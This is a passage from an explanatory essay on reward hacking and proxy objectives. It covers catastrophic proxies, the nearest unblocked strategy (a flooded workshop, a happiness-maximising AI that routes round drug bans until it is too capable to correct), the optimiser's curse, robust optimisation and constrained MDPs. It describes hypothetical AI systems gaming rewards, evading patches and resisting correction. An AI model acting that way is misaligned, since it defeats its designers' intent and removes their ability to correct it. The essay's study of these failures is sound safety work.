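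Even without this problem, there may be little choice of proxy. In a world with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them without ties. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce 12 of these rankings. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be made to tie without all four tying. With larger sets of varied policies, the reward can be rotated even less before some pair swaps order. A neural network stored in a computer has finitely many settings, so the theorem applies to it, but the proxies that the theorem guarantees may be almost indistinguishable from the true reward.

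It may be more practical to shrink the set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy, and proves under its assumptions that the proxy is unhackable on that pair. The proxy and the true reward therefore don't rank the two policies in opposite orders, which is what a designer most wants to know before replacing the reference policy with the optimised one. The proof doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training produces.

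Another option is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for errors in a planner's model of the world. It also proves that any two world models that rank policies differently reverse some pair of policies. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two models' transition probabilities differ by at most δ. Then no two policies can be reversed by more than ε under both models if 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, is less than √(ε/δ). With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this rules out such reversals for horizons shorter than 10 steps. Extending the guarantee to horizons ten times as long, with the same ε, requires δ to be a hundred times smaller.

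### A single wrong state

Cross and colleagues also consider imperfect proxies, but focus on the outcome of optimisation. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes a test of closeness to human values, then let it optimise the world. Cross and colleagues ask whether a disastrous value function could pass the test.

The paper defines an optimiser very broadly. An optimiser takes a target value function, a starting probability for each state of the world, and an amount of power k, and returns new probabilities. With k = 0 it changes nothing. More power never lowers the target's average value. As k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its maximum, and the average approaches that maximum. Both a process that shifts probability gradually and a planner that jumps straight to the best state fit this definition.

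A value function is *catastrophic* if every such optimiser, from every starting point, lowers the average human value to its minimum. It is *η-catastrophic* if human value always ends up at η or lower. The definition is demanding because it covers every optimiser. A value function that gives the best and worst states the same top score isn't catastrophic, because some optimisers will choose the best state even though others will choose the worst.

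In the first version of the model, the world has finitely many states, values run from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states in which the agent's values may differ from human values. The example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which one train turns, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The agent assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash 1.

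One optimiser in the paper multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × value) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Starting from equal probabilities, it gives these figures:

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a test that tolerates an error in even one state can let a catastrophic proxy pass. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 states, so the test would have to rule out an error in any one of them.

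The test can allow more errors in the proxy when people consider more states perfect. If people give a value of 1, the maximum, to m states, and use at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy must undervalue all m of those states and overvalue a worst one, so it needs m + 1 errors. With a thousand perfect settings at the large junction, the test could allow errors in about 0.1% of the states.

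The second version has a continuous world, a cube in n dimensions, with continuous value functions that reach both 0 and 1. The test samples states at random and limits how often the two value functions differ by more than some tolerance. For any human value function, tolerance and frequency limit, a catastrophic proxy exists. Cross and colleagues build one by slightly trimming the extremes of the human value function and adding a thin spike up to 1 at a state that people consider worst. A second spike, down to 0, keeps the function within the permitted class. If the spikes are thin enough, random samples will rarely land on them, but a strong enough optimiser will end up at the top of the first one.

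In many dimensions, the spike can be wide and still be hard to find. A region half as wide as the world in each of 50 dimensions takes up 0.5⁵⁰ of the world's volume, less than one part in a quadrillion, so a billion random tests would almost certainly miss it.

The researchers could test the worst states instead of sampling at random. If they tested only the worst state, and the agent's values had to be nearly correct there, no proxy could be completely catastrophic. But the spike could be very close to that state, where human value is almost as low, so an η-catastrophic proxy would still exist for any η above zero.

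### A restaurant that rewards satisfaction and provides none

The third version returns to the attributes of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but the agent's values now rise with every attribute that people care about and differ from human values only in how they trade one attribute against another. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that when the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a human value of η or less. This means that for every point on the frontier, some proxy that rewards everything people want is maximised there.

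Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. At one end of the frontier, the agent serves the most meals possible and customer satisfaction is zero. The theorem implies that optimising some proxy that rises with both attributes leads to this outcome.

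In one example of such a proxy, meals m and satisfaction s are each scored from 0 to 1, and the budget allows any combination with m² + s² ≤ 1. The owner values m + s.

| Proxy | Meals | Satisfaction | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + s | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 3m + s | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| m + s³/10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On this curved frontier, no proxy with fixed positive weights would eliminate satisfaction, because the first bit of satisfaction requires giving up almost no meals. The third proxy does eliminate it, because that proxy gives almost no reward for the first bit and more for each bit after that. So the result depends on allowing such reward functions. A designer who could guarantee that satisfaction counted at a steady rate, or with diminishing returns, would rule out the extreme outcome here. The same guarantee would not have helped at the hospital warehouse, where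 the frontier is straight and fixed weights were enough to leave the medicine behind.

The damage is also limited. The owner's value never falls below 1 on the frontier, so even the worst of these proxies reduces it by at most 29% from the best result. It can't lead to an empty restaurant with miserable customers, because the optimiser could then still increase both attributes. A complete catastrophe requires a feasible set with an unusual shape, such as a slanted rhombus, in which the state people like least is also on the frontier. Cross and colleagues call this possible but not terribly natural.

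### From possible to probable

All three theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but none gives the probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the spiked function as not particularly natural, and expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned with human values.

Calculating a chance requires a probability for each value function that training might produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, so an obvious candidate is a *simplicity prior*, which halves a function's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. The human railway values with an exception for crashes would then be less likely than the same values without it, because the exception takes extra code.

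But the length of a program depends on the programming language. One language might have a one-bit command for the function that rewards crashes, while another might need a thousand bits for it. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language (formally, of a universal Turing machine) can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. A useful estimate would have to start from evidence about which functions a particular training process tends to learn.

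Turner's shuffling argument gives a weaker result that doesn't depend on choosing a convenient programming language. If a program computes a reward function that doesn't favour keeping options open, a slightly longer program can compute the same function and then swap the rewards of certain states, so that the new function does favour it. If the swap takes c extra bits, the swapped functions together have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability of the originals. With c = 20, that factor is about one in a million. Turner thinks the true figure could be far higher, but the bound only shows that the probability isn't negligible in the mathematical sense.

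A different test would exclude the worst proxies by requiring the agent's values to be within 0.1 of the human values in every state. At the railway junction, the crash could then score at most 0.1 and the best setting at least 0.8, so no strong optimiser would choose the crash. Wentworth's argument about proxies that are close everywhere extends this result to any world.

Winter Cross, the lead author, acknowledges that such a bound works but doubts that anyone could enforce it. A change to either function in one tiny region can drastically change the largest disagreement between them, so no number of random samples can establish it. A guarantee that both functions change only gradually from state to state would help, because each test would then cover nearby states too. But even if each test covered a region half as wide as the world in every dimension, a 50-dimensional world would still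 require about 10¹⁵ tests.

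## Why does forbidding one bad solution often produce a similar one?

Designers who can't exclude every bad proxy in advance can still forbid a solution they dislike once an agent finds it, then run the agent again. But the next solution is often similar to the forbidden one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term *edge instantiation* for the problem that starts this cycle, which is that the option that maximises a reward tends to lie at an extreme its designers find strange. One of his examples builds on Bill Hibbard's suggestion of giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system with this goal would fill everything within reach with microscopic smiling faces. They would be microscopic because a fixed amount of matter makes the most faces when each is as small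 as possible. The result is extreme because the system maximises the number of faces, whereas the loose wording of the goal would by itself only make the result hard to predict.

In another example, an agent has to fill a cauldron in a workshop. The designer is thinking of about four buckets of water, but the reward rises with the amount of water connected to the inside of the cauldron, and a flood counts for more than a full cauldron. So the agent floods the workshop. The designer then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, which seems generous, since four ten-litre buckets hold 40. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers, the helpers build more helpers, and together they flood the workshop again. (Giving full marks for four buckets doesn't settle the matter, because an agent can still flood the room to make sure of them.)

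The agent obeyed the ban and found what Yudkowsky calls the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the option most like the forbidden one among those the ban's wording does not cover.

### Why the new solution lies beside the ban

Suppose the warehouse robots cross an open floor, and the shortest path runs right beside the packers' bench. If they stay d metres from the bench, they make 100 − d² deliveries an hour. The packers need 5 metres of clearance, but the designer, who has just seen a near miss, only forbids passing within 1 metre. The robots now pass at exactly 1 metre and make 99 deliveries an hour instead of 100.

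The ban changed little because both the reward and the danger vary gradually with distance. A path slightly further from the bench is nearly as fast and nearly as dangerous as the forbidden one. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the designer should expect this. The agent tried the forbidden behaviour because it scored well, so some similar behaviours probably score well too.

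A search returns the best remaining option, which is close to the forbidden one only if nothing further away scores better. If a path on the far side of the hall allowed 99.5 deliveries an hour, the robots would take it under the 1-metre ban and stay well away from the packers.

The designer of the path rule can also solve the problem permanently by raising the minimum distance to 2, 3, 4 and then 5 metres, because only distance matters. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes a case that keeps needing new patches.

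An AI system whose goal is to make people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. After some upgrades, it can also think of giving people heroin. The programmers catch this plan in time and add a 100-point penalty for it. The system next plans to use cocaine, and then a new drug that isn't on any list. When the programmers extend the penalty to all psychoactive drugs that the system gives by force, the system plans to build a separate machine to give them, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. The programmers then penalise persuading people to use drugs, and the system goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates, and by then it is too capable for anyone to change its goals.

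In symbols, the system maximises a reward Uᵢ in round i and reaches a result Xᵢ that the programmers dislike. They subtract a penalty Pᵢ that covers Xᵢ, so the new reward is

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ.

At first the best option under the new reward is acceptable. When the system's options expand, the best option becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ just enough to avoid the penalty. This happens because Uᵢ₊₁ still includes the original reward for drug-induced happiness, and the patches cancel it only in the cases they list. A period without problems after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch is complete.

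Something similar happened with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. A comment beneath *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes his account. The rules required each fleet to keep a share of its tonnage away from the fighting as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged front-line ships. The rules allowed such swaps, but players had only made them in desperation near the end of a battle. The tournament's directors made swapping slower from 1982 on. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility. This is a real example of a search and patches to the rules, but it is a single case, told by the program's own creator.

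### Three preconditions

Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem to keep returning:

1. The system searches by consequences, so anything else that leads to the same result can replace a forbidden action.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden option.
3. The designers have no complete specification of what they value in that domain.

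A machine that follows a fixed script doesn't choose its actions by their consequences. If its owner deletes a step, the machine skips it and doesn't look for another way to get the same result.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a simple domain. Suppose a designer forbids a program to play in the centre square, which lies on four of the eight winning lines. The program will take the next-best square, but the designer can check the eight remaining squares and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre, since each corner lies on three lines and each side square on two.

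Chess has far too many positions to check this way, but its rules define exactly what counts as a win. If a program pursues wins, its designers don't have to forbid moves that look bizarre, because winning is all they want from it. The definition helps only if the program is good at pursuing wins. Arbital imagines an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If the designers forbid that, the program may well move its queen to the left edge for the same reason, because the ban doesn't fix the way it evaluates moves.

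Laws against profitable practices often meet all three preconditions. When a legislature bans such a practice, another that barely complies with the letter of the law often replaces it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that a system built to maximise something minus an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed". But he thought that reasonable designers wouldn't build such a system, so the problem counted against one approach and not against advanced AI in general. Yudkowsky suggested that they disagreed about whether advanced agents will take the maximum of anything over a rich space of options. He expected them to, including the agents Christiano had in mind, which choose the actions their overseers would approve of.

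If Christiano is right about what people will build, the argument is sound but applies to few real systems. But designers still add penalties one at a time, as a recent example from language model training shows.

### Learning what the patches have in common

In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. Its owner adds the patch "don't break any white vases". The robot then breaks a blue vase, so the owner forbids breaking those too, and later does the same for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases, and black vases with cloisonné enamel.

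Alternatively, the robot could treat the patches as examples and learn what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong notes that even the ban on white vases requires some learning of this kind, because it has to apply in every room and light.

Learning from patches that don't resemble each other would be harder. Armstrong's list includes not breaking vases, not vacuuming the cat, not using bleach on paintings and not obeying orders from a drunk person. He left open whether a system could infer from these that it shouldn't imprison small children, and whether it could do so without learning to manipulate the people who write the patches. In a later comment, apparently also by Armstrong, he wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post.

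One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple, smooth functions. "Don't break vases" is a simpler rule than "don't break white vases", so a network is more likely to learn the broader ban. Someone replied that this argument fails whenever the unwanted rule is simpler. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest rule that fits the data, and a system that learns it will try to get the button pressed.

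Another commenter found the vase patches unrealistic, because a grandfather who shouts at a child for breaking a white vase doesn't have to add that the blue ones matter too, and people who patch today's chatbots know how to write a fairly general rule. The objection is fair for the vase colours, but it applies less well to the heroin story, where the programmers did write broader and broader rules.

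*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps a growing list of penalties, and a judge checks single responses against each one. Before a candidate joins the list, a language model compares it with the existing entries and rejects it if it rewords one or is a special case of one. If the list already covered vases, for example, white and blue vases would not become separate entries. The model is also told to treat doubtful cases as already covered. This keeps the list short and stops overlapping penalties from punishing one behaviour several times. But if an old entry only roughly covers a new trick, whether the judge catches it will depend on how broadly it interprets the entry.

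Arbital gives a reason to doubt that labelled examples will ever be enough to teach a system what "low-value" means. The word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules with a very complicated shape, and the article argues that "low-value" covers something at least as complicated. If designers could teach a system everything they mean by "low-value", they could tell it "do this, but not in a low-value way" and would need no other patches. Otherwise, a set of labelled examples will probably leave some directions uncovered.

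Whether that problem rules out using a learned concept depends on how accurate the concept has to be. People can't say exactly what counts as poisonous either, but they eat safely by avoiding doubtful cases.

### When the check is noisy

A learned concept will be slightly wrong in places, and a strong search may find them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a system that has learned two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible. The paper argues that if the system's concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can generate a wide range of ways to make money, some of them will probably count as honest by its standard but dishonest by ours.

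The same problem arises in engineering when only a compute-intensive simulation or a physical experiment can test the true limit. Engineers use a sample of tests to fit an estimate of the limit that is easier to compute, then optimise under that estimate. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) explains that the estimate can err in two directions. Where it is too strict, anything it accepts is safe, but the optimiser may miss some good options. Where it is too lenient, the optimiser may choose something that breaks the true limit.

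Search makes this worse. Suppose a warehouse floor can bear loads of up to 40 kilograms. A scale checks each load, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. A load that weighs 42 kilograms is one standard deviation over the limit, so the scale accepts it about 16% of the time. Suppose a robot can choose among 20 such loads, with an independent error for each. The chance that the scale rejects all of them is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so at least one passes 97% of the time. If heavier loads earn more reward, the robot will take an overweight load whenever one passes. It doesn't have to manipulate the scale or identify which readings are wrong.

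The designer can add a safety margin by setting the scale to reject anything that reads above 38 or 36 kilograms.

| Scale rejects readings above | One 42 kg load passes | At least one of 20 passes | At least one of 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg | 16% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 38 kg | 2.3% | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 36 kg | 0.13% | 2.7% | 74% |

So a margin that is large enough for 20 options is too small for 1,000. It also matters that the errors are independent. If the scale misread every load by the same amount that day, all 20 would pass or fail together, and the chance that any passed would stay at 16%.

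Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies analysts who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are right on average, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 20 options, the figure would be 1.87.

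A check selects for errors in the same way. The scale reads a 42-kilogram load correctly on average, but the 42-kilogram loads that pass at the 40-kilogram setting have an average reading of about 39. Anyone who saw only the readings for accepted loads would conclude that the robot was staying comfortably within the limit.

In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their numbers but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. The scale is also more reliable when a load is far from the limit. A 50-kilogram load is five standard deviations over the limit and would pass less than once in a million weighings. Errors of this kind mostly let through options that are slightly over the limit. Explaining a flooded workshop requires a check that is badly wrong about some cases, as the ban on moving 50 kilograms was wrong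 about helpers.

Small violations can still be serious if the optimiser has left no room for error. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested this on 90 linear programming problems from the well-known NETLIB collection. They solved each problem as written, and examined what would happen if some of its numbers were slightly inaccurate.

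In *Robust Optimization* (2009), Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski examine one constraint of PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.4, and the best solution makes it equal to 23.4 to within the computer's precision. The sum has one positive term of about 104,958 and several negative terms totalling about −104,935. An error of 0.1% in the negative terms can therefore change the sum by 105, which is about 450% of the required value.

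That is the worst case. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution broke the constraint half the time, as expected for a point exactly on a limit. In 18% of trials, it missed by more than 150% of the required value.

Errors of only 0.01% led to violations of more than 50% in 13 of the collection's 90 problems, so this fragility is common but not universal. In six of the 13, the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

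The remedy is to require each constraint to hold for every value the uncertain numbers might take. For errors of up to 0.1%, the resulting *robust* solution was less than 1% worse than the original in every NETLIB problem.

Robustness sometimes requires giving up more performance. In *Robust optimization* (2002), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna of 40 rings to send an almost uniform signal within one range of angles and leak as little as possible elsewhere. Without errors, the best design had a leakage level of 0.018. When they simulated 100 antennas with random errors of up to 0.1% in the settings of the rings, the leakage ranged from 97 to 536. A robust design had a leakage of 0.065 without errors, more than three times as much as the best design, but it stayed at about 0.065 with the same errors.

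In all these cases, engineers could roughly estimate how large the errors might be and leave enough room for them. No percentage added to the 50-kilogram limit would have covered helpers, because a margin protects against errors in a quantity the designer thought to measure, and the helpers got round the ban by moving material that wasn't counted under it.

### The case for simple constraints

Some people think stories like the cauldron prove much less than they seem to. In a typical discussion, a newcomer proposes a goal with a constraint, and someone finds a loophole that ends in disaster. This repeats with each new constraint until the newcomer gives up. The exchange is good evidence that the proposed goals were unsafe, but it shows that constraints are hopeless only if the chance of disaster stays high however many are added. If one constraint lowers it from 99% to 90% and the next lowers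 it to 80%, the process looks more like debugging, and the newcomer should keep adding constraints.

There are reasons to expect constraints to lower the chance that a system takes over the world. Taking over requires a certain level of capability, and doing it without breaking the constraints requires a higher one. Very capable systems are harder to build than less capable ones, so the first dangerous systems will probably be below the higher level. Taking over would also be only a means to some other goal, so the constraints only have to make it less attractive than doing the job in the ordinary way.

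Suppose a system has to make at most a million paperclips within a year, for less than $10,000, without causing anyone's death, even indirectly, and without taking more than ten years off the lives of any group of people. Each limit covers gaps in the others. With only the cap, the system might hide for decades and gather power to be sure of reaching its million, but the deadline prevents that. With only the deadline, it might release self-copying machines that keep running after the year ends, but the ban on deaths rules these out because they would kill someone. With only the ban on deaths, it might imprison everybody, though doing so without a single death would be extremely hard. If the plan gave each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-billion chance of dying, the chance that nobody died would be about 0.03%.

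*Absolutist AI* (2023) gives an argument for making some bans absolute. If a system calculates that it should kill millions of innocent people, it is much more likely that its goals are wrong than that we would want it to do so. A ban that no amount of reward can outweigh would then protect us even if it didn't correct the goals.

This case is strong against the precondition about rich domains. Most of the patches in the heroin story forbid a particular method, which always leaves others. A deadline or a ban on an outcome applies to every method, including those nobody has thought of. In the workshop, a two-minute limit would rule out building helpers, along with every other slow plan. It would still allow quick plans, such as breaking the water pipe, but a ban on wetting the floor would rule those out too.

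To write an absolute ban, the designer only has to describe one kind of disaster well enough, not everything that people want. Defenders of the approach accept that milder harms remain possible. *Absolutist AI* warns that a ban on killing could give a system an incentive to make people so miserable that they kill themselves. Banning indirect deaths as well covers this case, but it requires the system to trace long chains of effects, and almost any large project has some chance of contributing to a death somewhere. One suggested version blocks an action only if the chance of a death is above 90%, which would permit an action with an 85% chance. Another version counts the expected loss of life over all the system's actions, which would narrow this gap. Both versions rely on the system's predictions, which are a noisy check.

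The paperclip system still chooses actions by their consequences, though the cap leaves it much less to pursue. Paperclips beyond the first million add no reward, but the system may still increase its expected reward by making the first million more certain.

Tight limits can make a system less useful, since one that looks only a minute ahead can't plan a long project. But loose limits may remove most of the incentive to acquire resources. A cap of a trillion paperclips would hardly restrict a manufacturer, yet it would remove nearly all that a paperclip maximiser could gain by seizing the matter of the universe.

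Both sides accept that a patch may work only until the system's options expand, as happens each time in the heroin story. They disagree about whether constraints can keep the capability needed to cause a disaster above the capability that systems actually have. That seems much more plausible for a few broad limits on time, money and outcomes than for a list of forbidden drugs. This approach also assumes that the system has the goal its designers wrote, and that nobody else builds one without the constraints.

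### Listing what is allowed

Yudkowsky proposes that the system keep to options close to those people have approved. New options would then start out blocked, instead of being allowed until people forbid them.

The difficulty is to decide what counts as close. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a person has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit these answers:

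| Rule | Accepts 7? | Accepts 9? | Accepts −1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | No | No |

A learner that prefers the simplest rule will choose "all odd numbers". An agent asked to produce the largest number in that category can go arbitrarily high, whereas under any of the other rules it would stop at 19. Yudkowsky wants a rule that is still fairly simple but accepts as little as possible, such as the one about primes. The rule that accepts only the four examples is too narrow, because the agent could never do anything new.

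The article applies this to an AI system that has to make a burrito. To write a list of bans, the designers would have to think of every way a burrito could be dangerous. Showing the system one poisoned with botulinum toxin might not teach it to avoid ricin, and showing it both might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. With a conservative rule, they could show it five good burritos that happen to contain no poison, and it would not be allowed to add any. The system should also be conservative in how it makes the burrito, buying ingredients and cooking them even if it could build one with nanomachines. If an unusual step seemed much better, the system could flag it for a person to check.

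A commenter on Arbital suggested the different approach of making the thing most likely to be a burrito instead of the most burrito-like thing. In the number example, someone unsure which of the four rules is right would choose 13, which satisfies all of them, over −1, which satisfies only one. Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches are equivalent. The commenter accepted that both depend on having a good set of candidate rules.

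Familiar options can still be bad. Arbital acknowledges that a conservative system with the goal of producing smiles might give people heroin, because heroin is an existing drug with well-known effects. A strong enough optimiser may also find the dangerous options that a narrow rule accepts, even if there are only a few, so the rule would need to be free of the kind of loopholes that the list of bans had.

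Allowing only approved options is certain to exclude good ones that nobody has approved. Suppose the warehouse robots drive at 2 metres per second and may use only routes that a person has inspected, the best of which is 100 metres per delivery. A new corridor opens that would cut this to 80. Until someone inspects it, each robot makes 12 deliveries in ten minutes instead of 15. With a list of bans, the robots could have used the corridor at once, but they could also have used one that ran through the staff canteen if nobody had banned it.

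## Does a larger penalty make a constraint hold?

A designer can allow an option but penalise the agent for taking it, rather than banning it or requiring someone's approval. If the agent keeps taking the option despite the penalty, the obvious response is to increase the penalty.

The delivery robot from earlier earns 10x − x²/2 for delivering x parcels an hour, with a limit of 6. The designer could replace the hard cap with a penalty of p points for each parcel over 6. Above the limit, speeding up slightly would then add reward at a rate of 10 − x and penalties at a rate of p. If p is below 4, the robot speeds up past 6 until 10 − x equals p. If p is 4 or more, going past 6 lowers its total reward, so it stays at the limit.

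| Penalty per parcel over 6 | Parcels an hour | Parcels an hour if the underlying reward doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |

The turning point of 4 is the shadow price of the cap, and a penalty of this kind holds only if it is at least that large. Raising it further makes no difference, so penalties of 5 and 5,000 both keep the robot at 6. But if the company doubles every number in the underlying reward and forgets to double the penalty of 5, the shadow price rises to 8 and the robot goes up to 7.5.

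The rule needs a correction if the reward isn't concave. The robot with a two-speed gearbox can drive at 1.5 or 3 metres per second under a limit of 2. Raising the limit slightly gains nothing, so the shadow price is zero. But a tiny penalty won't stop the robot from driving at 3 and doubling its deliveries. The penalty per unit of violation has to exceed the gain per unit for violations of any size. With diminishing returns, the smallest violations gain the most per unit, so checking the shadow price is enough.

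### Penalties that start gently

Gradient-based training methods work best with smooth functions, so a designer may prefer a penalty that starts at zero and grows with the square of the violation, such as (w/2)(x − 6)². With this penalty, the robot still exceeds the limit of 6 parcels an hour however large w is, though by less as w grows. It delivers 7 parcels an hour with w = 3 and 6.04 with w = 99.

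At the limit of 6 parcels, the slope of the squared penalty is zero while the slope of the reward is 4, so a small step over the limit always adds more reward than penalty. The robot stops where the two slopes match, 4/(1 + w) parcels over the limit. To reduce the excess to a thousandth of a parcel, the designer needs a penalty weight of w = 3,999. Alternatively, she can keep w = 99 and start the penalty at 5.96 instead of 6, but she has to know the shadow price to choose that margin.

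Very steep penalties also make training harder. With w = 99, the slope at 7 parcels is 3 − 99 = −96. An optimiser that moves by a tenth of the slope would jump from 7 parcels to −2.6.

### A limit that no fixed price can hold

For some limits, no penalty per unit of harm is the right size. Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between action A, which brings 1 point of reward and 1 unit of harm, and action B, which brings neither. The harm might be engine noise or fumes, where people care about the total, and it must average no more than 0.3 units per choice. The best policy within this limit takes A 30% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.3.

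The machine always takes A if the penalty is below 1 per unit of harm, because A is then worth more than B, and always takes B if the penalty is above 1. At exactly 1, both actions and every mixture of them are worth zero, so the reward doesn't favour 30% over 3% or 90%. The shadow price of this limit is 1, so setting the penalty equal to the shadow price doesn't select the right policy.

The expected reward of a mixture of two policies always lies between the expected rewards of those policies. But the designer ranks the 30% policy above both always taking A, which breaks the limit, and always taking B, which earns nothing. In the polytope of occupancy measures, the harm limit cuts across an edge and creates a new corner partway along it. No reward function on the original states and actions has its only maximum at that corner.

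A problem of this type, called a constrained Markov decision process, has one reward to maximise and one or more others whose totals must reach given thresholds. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why one can't solve such problems in general by finding the right weights and adding the rewards together, a mistake he calls the "scalarization fallacy". Some deterministic policy is always optimal for a single reward, but with constraints every deterministic policy may be worse than the best random one.

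He compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She leaves him nothing to exploit only if she also mixes evenly. Setting the penalty at its ideal value is like fixing Bob's strategy, because the right policy then ties with others for best.

Constraints also change what information a policy needs. In Szepesvári's example, an agent starts on the left or on the right. Starting on the right adds one point to the constraint total. On the left, the agent can stay and score nothing, or move right, which adds a point of ordinary reward but subtracts a point from the constraint total. That total must average at least zero. If 80% of starts are on the left, the agent may move right in a quarter of them, because the 20% of starts on the right add just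 enough points to offset those moves. If only 60% are on the left, it may move right in two thirds of them. The right action on the left therefore depends on how often other runs start on the right, which the agent can't observe from its current state.

Little randomness is needed, since with n constraints some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. Even so, Szepesvári expects people to object to random decisions in a self-driving car, where someone has to answer for each decision. A deterministic policy can earn less. In the A and B example, the best one always chooses B and earns 0 instead of 0.3. In general, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every large case.

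*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol task with the same problem. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base, where it can't stay for two steps running. An optimal policy is to choose evenly between the two permitted moves at every step, which gives a third of the time in each place. If the agent is instead rewarded with 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed bonus for each step in a region, its behaviour depends on the two bonuses. If both are below 1, it returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that region and stays. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

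### What this means for the reward hypothesis

These examples bear on the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It states that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting when a problem has constraints of this kind. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than affirming or rejecting it outright.

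In the A and B example, a penalty can work if it applies to the machine's average harm instead of to each action. If the machine loses 2 points for each unit by which its average harm exceeds 0.3, then taking A 30% of the time is the single best policy. But this penalty isn't a reward function in the usual sense, because the effect of one use of A on the score depends on what the machine does the rest of the time. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that rewards which depend only on the state and action, and don't change over time, can't express the wider class of goals that includes this one.

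The designer can also give the agent a memory. If the agent's state includes a running total of harm, an ordinary reward function can punish A only when that total is too high. The agent can then take A three times in every ten by counting, without choosing at random. The impossibility result therefore applies only if the designer leaves the agent's states and actions unchanged.

### Constraints or fixed weights?

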